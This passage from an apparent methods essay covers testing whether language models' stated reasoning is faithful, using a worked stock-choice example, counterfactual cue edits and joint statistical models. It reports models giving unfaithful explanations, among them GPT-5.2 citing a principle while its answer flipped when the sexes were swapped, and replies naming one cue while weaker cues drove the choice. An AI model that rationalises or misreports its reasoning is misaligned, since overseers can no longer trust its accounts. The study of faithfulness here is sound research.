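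In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Each model answered each case only once, so in a few of these cases the explanation may have been accurate and the answer may have changed at random. The *Phineas and Ferb* case is much more convincing because it has thirty replies per version.

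How much an explanation helps readers predict a model's behaviour also depends on the test. When Karvonen and colleagues tested predictions of mistakes and other unexpected behaviour, the explanations of two untrained models didn't help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models, but the size of the benefit depended on who made the predictions and how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

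A researcher can ask the model which edit would change its answer, then try that edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at suggesting such edits. One style of prompt made the suggested edits smaller and more like human reasoning, but less likely to change the model's decision, so a researcher still has to test a plausible suggestion.

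Changing one cue at a time can miss a cue's influence when another cue supports the same choice. If the share trend and the reserves both favour A, removing either one may not change the choice, even though both contributed. The researcher can check whether the probability of choosing A changes, or change both cues together.

None of these tests relies on a fitted strategy, and the nurse and *Phineas and Ferb* cases are hard to dismiss. Models do give unfaithful explanations, so showing that a strategy fit is unreliable doesn't show that the model's explanation is faithful.

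### A model with 200 choices

Suppose a language model answers 200 stock problems, each in a fresh context, and writes its reasoning before each answer. On 15 of the problems, the share trend favours A and two weaker cues favour B, so TTB picks A and WADD picks B. The model picks B on 10 of these. On 12 of the 15, a coder records that the reasoning cites only the share trend.

At least seven replies must therefore cite only the share trend and then choose the stock that the trend counts against (12 + 10 − 15 = 7). The researcher should reread these replies before calculating anything, because a reply such as "A has the trend, but B looks stronger overall" names one cue but describes weighing several. Suppose a second coder confirms that all 12 replies present the share trend as the only reason.

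Four explanations for the disagreement remain. The fitted strategies may be wrong (misfit), there may be too few good items, the model may switch strategies and report each one accurately (a mixture), or the stated reasoning may be unfaithful. The table shows the result expected under each explanation at five steps.

| Step | Misfit | Poor items | Mixture | Unfaithful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
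| 1. Count the diagnostic items and add more | The mismatch remains | The fitted label may change | The choices stay divided | The mismatch remains |
| 2. Test absolute fit | The fit fails | The test has little power | Departures cluster on diagnostic items | WADD passes, if its theory of errors is right |
| 3. Refit with the stated cue order | The fit improves greatly if the order was the problem | Several orders fit about equally well | Little improvement | Little improvement |
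| 4. Let the text select the strategy on each trial | Little improvement | Too few trials to tell | The fit improves greatly | The text predicts choices poorly |
| 5. Change only the weaker cues, and look at replies that cite only the top cue | No change, if the stated rule is right | No change, if the model uses TTB | No change | The choices follow the weaker cues |

#### Counting the items

The 15 diagnostic items are only 7.5% of the total. If the model chose between the two stocks at random on these items, it would pick one stock or the other at least ten times in 30% of runs.

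The rest of the data can make this weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose the other 185 items are easy, TTB and WADD agree on them, and the model makes the predicted choice on 183. If all 200 items share one error rate, the choices are about 3.4 million times as probable under WADD as under TTB. If the 15 conflict items have their own error rate, capped at .50, the ratio on those items is only 2.3. The larger ratio depends on assuming that the conflict items are as easy as the others.

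The remedy is to use more diagnostic items. Using 60 instead of 15 would reduce the standard error around a WADD rate of two thirds from 12 percentage points to 6.

#### Testing absolute fit

WADD mispredicts seven choices, five of them on the 15 diagnostic items. If the seven errors were spread at random over the 200 items, the chance of at least five falling on diagnostic items would be about 1 in 44,000. TTB mispredicts 12 choices, 10 of them on the diagnostic items. So neither strategy, applied with a constant error rate, produced these choices.

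So the researcher can't yet conclude that the model used WADD while its text describes TTB. But this failure doesn't show that the text is accurate, because a model that weighs all the cues and makes more errors on close calls would show the same pattern, as would a model that mixes strategies.

#### Using the stated order

The next step is to fit a version of TTB that checks the cues in the order the model gives. Here the replies put the share trend first, as standard TTB does. Any version that checks the share trend first picks A on all 15 items, whatever the order of the other three cues, so it gets 10 wrong.

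The researcher should also try other cue orders, since the model might consistently follow one that it doesn't report. Suppose the 15 items contain five of each possible pair of weaker cues, and the model chooses B on four items in one group and three in each of the other two. No fixed order can match more than 10 of the 15 choices, because the model doesn't choose consistently within any group.

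#### Letting the text select the strategy

Perhaps the model really did use TTB on the 12 trials where it cites only the share trend, and WADD on the other three. The split of choices that most favours this idea is:

| Reasoning | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only the share trend | 5 | 7 |
| Cites weaker cues too | 0 | 3 |

If the model used the strategy its text describes on each trial, it must have made seven errors on these 15 items. That assumption gives a BIC of 78.7, compared with 66.0 for WADD alone and 51.8 for a mixture that ignores the text (lower is better). The model may well be mixing strategies, but its text doesn't identify which one it is using. The model did choose B in all three replies that cite weaker cues, but a random shuffle would produce that pattern 26% of the time.

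#### Changing the weaker cues

The text could still be an honest plan that the model carries out badly. To test this, the researcher makes a second version of each of the 15 items, in which the share trend still favours A but the weaker cues are the same for both stocks. The model answers each version 20 times, each time in a fresh context.

Suppose 240 of the 300 replies to each version cite only the share trend. Among those replies, the model chooses B 140 times on the original items (58%) and 12 times on the edited ones (5%), with a drop on every item. The choices follow the weaker cues, although the replies cite only the share trend. Random slips in reading the share trend would have continued at about the same rate on the edited items, and an honest mixture would have produced few choices of B in these replies on either version.

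This result is evidence against the stated reasoning, whichever rule the model uses to combine the cues. If the replies are otherwise comparable, the weaker cues changed the choice in about half of the replies that gave the share trend as the only reason for the choice on an original item. The remaining replies are inconclusive, because a choice of A is consistent with either account.

The researcher could make the result more secure with a control edit that changes the company names and leaves all the cues alone, which would show how often choices change for irrelevant reasons. An unchanged choice would have been weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful than a changed choice is that it is unfaithful, because a steeply weighted sum can make the same choices as TTB.

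### Treating the stated strategy as fallible data

The fourth step assumed that the text was always right, while a fit that uses only choices gives it no weight at all. A joint model takes a middle course. It treats the strategy on each trial as unknown, and the choice and the text as two imperfect clues to it:

*p*(choice, text) = Σ_z *p*(*z*) × *p*(choice | *z*) × *p*(text | *z*)

Here *z* is the strategy, *p*(*z*) is how often the model uses it, and *p*(choice | *z*) includes the application error rate. The last term includes a separate error rate for the text, which is how often the coded text names the wrong strategy. Each strategy should have its own text error rate, because a model that often describes weighing as TTB might rarely describe TTB as weighing.

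The 15 diagnostic items can't determine these rates. Two very different accounts reproduce the table of choices and reasoning exactly:

- The model never makes an application error. It weighs the cues on 10 trials, and its text wrongly describes seven of those as TTB, an error rate of 70%.
- The text is always right. The model uses TTB on 12 trials and picks the wrong stock on seven of them, an error rate of 58%.

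The second account implies that the model does worse than chance, but this is weak evidence against it. Capping application errors at 50% makes the 12 choices only 1.2 times less probable under that account. The 1% error rate on the easy items is better evidence against it, but only if the conflict items are about as easy.

To tell the two accounts apart, the researcher needs trials on which the model's strategy is known by other means. One option is to train a model on choices generated by a known rule, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and check that its new choices follow the rule. Another is to hide the cue values and record which ones the model requests.

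Suppose a researcher has 100 trials on which the model is known to have weighed the cues, and its explanation cites only the top cue on 60 of them. The explanation is then wrong on 60% of weighing trials, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. Suppose also that it is wrong on only 5% of known take-the-best (TTB) trials. An explanation that cites only the top cue is then weak evidence for TTB, because it is only about 1.6 times as likely under TTB as under weighing (.95 to .60). An explanation that also cites the weaker cues is stronger evidence for weighing, because it is 8 times as likely under weighing as under TTB (.40 to .05).

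These rates are useful only if the known trials resemble the ones in dispute. For example, if the researcher tells the model to weigh the cues, its explanation may repeat the instruction and look more accurate than usual. The known trials should also be about as difficult as the disputed ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations from .33 to .80, so error rates measured on easy items may be too low for items on which the cues conflict.

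The joint model also assumes that, once the strategy is known, errors in the text are unrelated to errors in the choice. Rationalization breaks this assumption because the text agrees with the choice only because it was produced to justify it. The joint model then overestimates how accurately the text reports the strategy.

Matton and colleagues use a related statistical approach that pools information across questions. They assume that similar factors have effects of similar size within a dataset, so they need fewer replies per question. They then estimate how closely the explanations track those effects, for each question and overall. In the stock case, their approach could combine the effects of the weaker cues across all 15 items. But it estimates effects from edited questions, so it doesn't require identifying which strategy the model used.

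### Can excuses save any explanation?

A comparison can go wrong in so many ways that a defender of the model could always suggest another. If the text contradicts WADD, the model may be using an unlisted strategy. If no listed strategy fits, it may be switching between several. If the text doesn't track the switches, the coder may have misread it. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they could be used to dismiss any evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

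I think this is a serious objection to raising doubts after seeing the results. Researchers can also use the same freedom to condemn a model, by trying different codings and strategy sets until a mismatch appears. Fixing the predictions before collecting the test data addresses both problems.

In the stock case, the researcher would write down the coding rule, the edit, the number of replies and the result that would count against the text. To define that result, the researcher could follow Karvonen and colleagues, who count an edit as changing a behaviour if it shifts the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is 15 points or less. They treat results in between as inconclusive. The drop from 58% to 5% is 53 points, so it would count as a change.

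A defender can still propose an excuse, but it must also make a testable prediction. If the model switches strategies and reports them honestly, it should rarely choose B when its text cites only the share trend. If the model misread the table, its mistakes should continue when the weaker cues are equal. If someone thinks of an excuse only after seeing the results, the researcher can test it on new items. Researchers should take an excuse seriously if it passes a test it could have failed, even if it looked convenient at first.

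The test can still be wrong even when the predictions are fixed. The edit might make the problem look strange, or the threshold might be too high to detect a small but real influence. The test also can't check some possible reasons for the disagreement, such as a steeply weighted sum that gives the same choices as TTB. The researcher should report those cases as undecided instead of counting them for or against the explanation.
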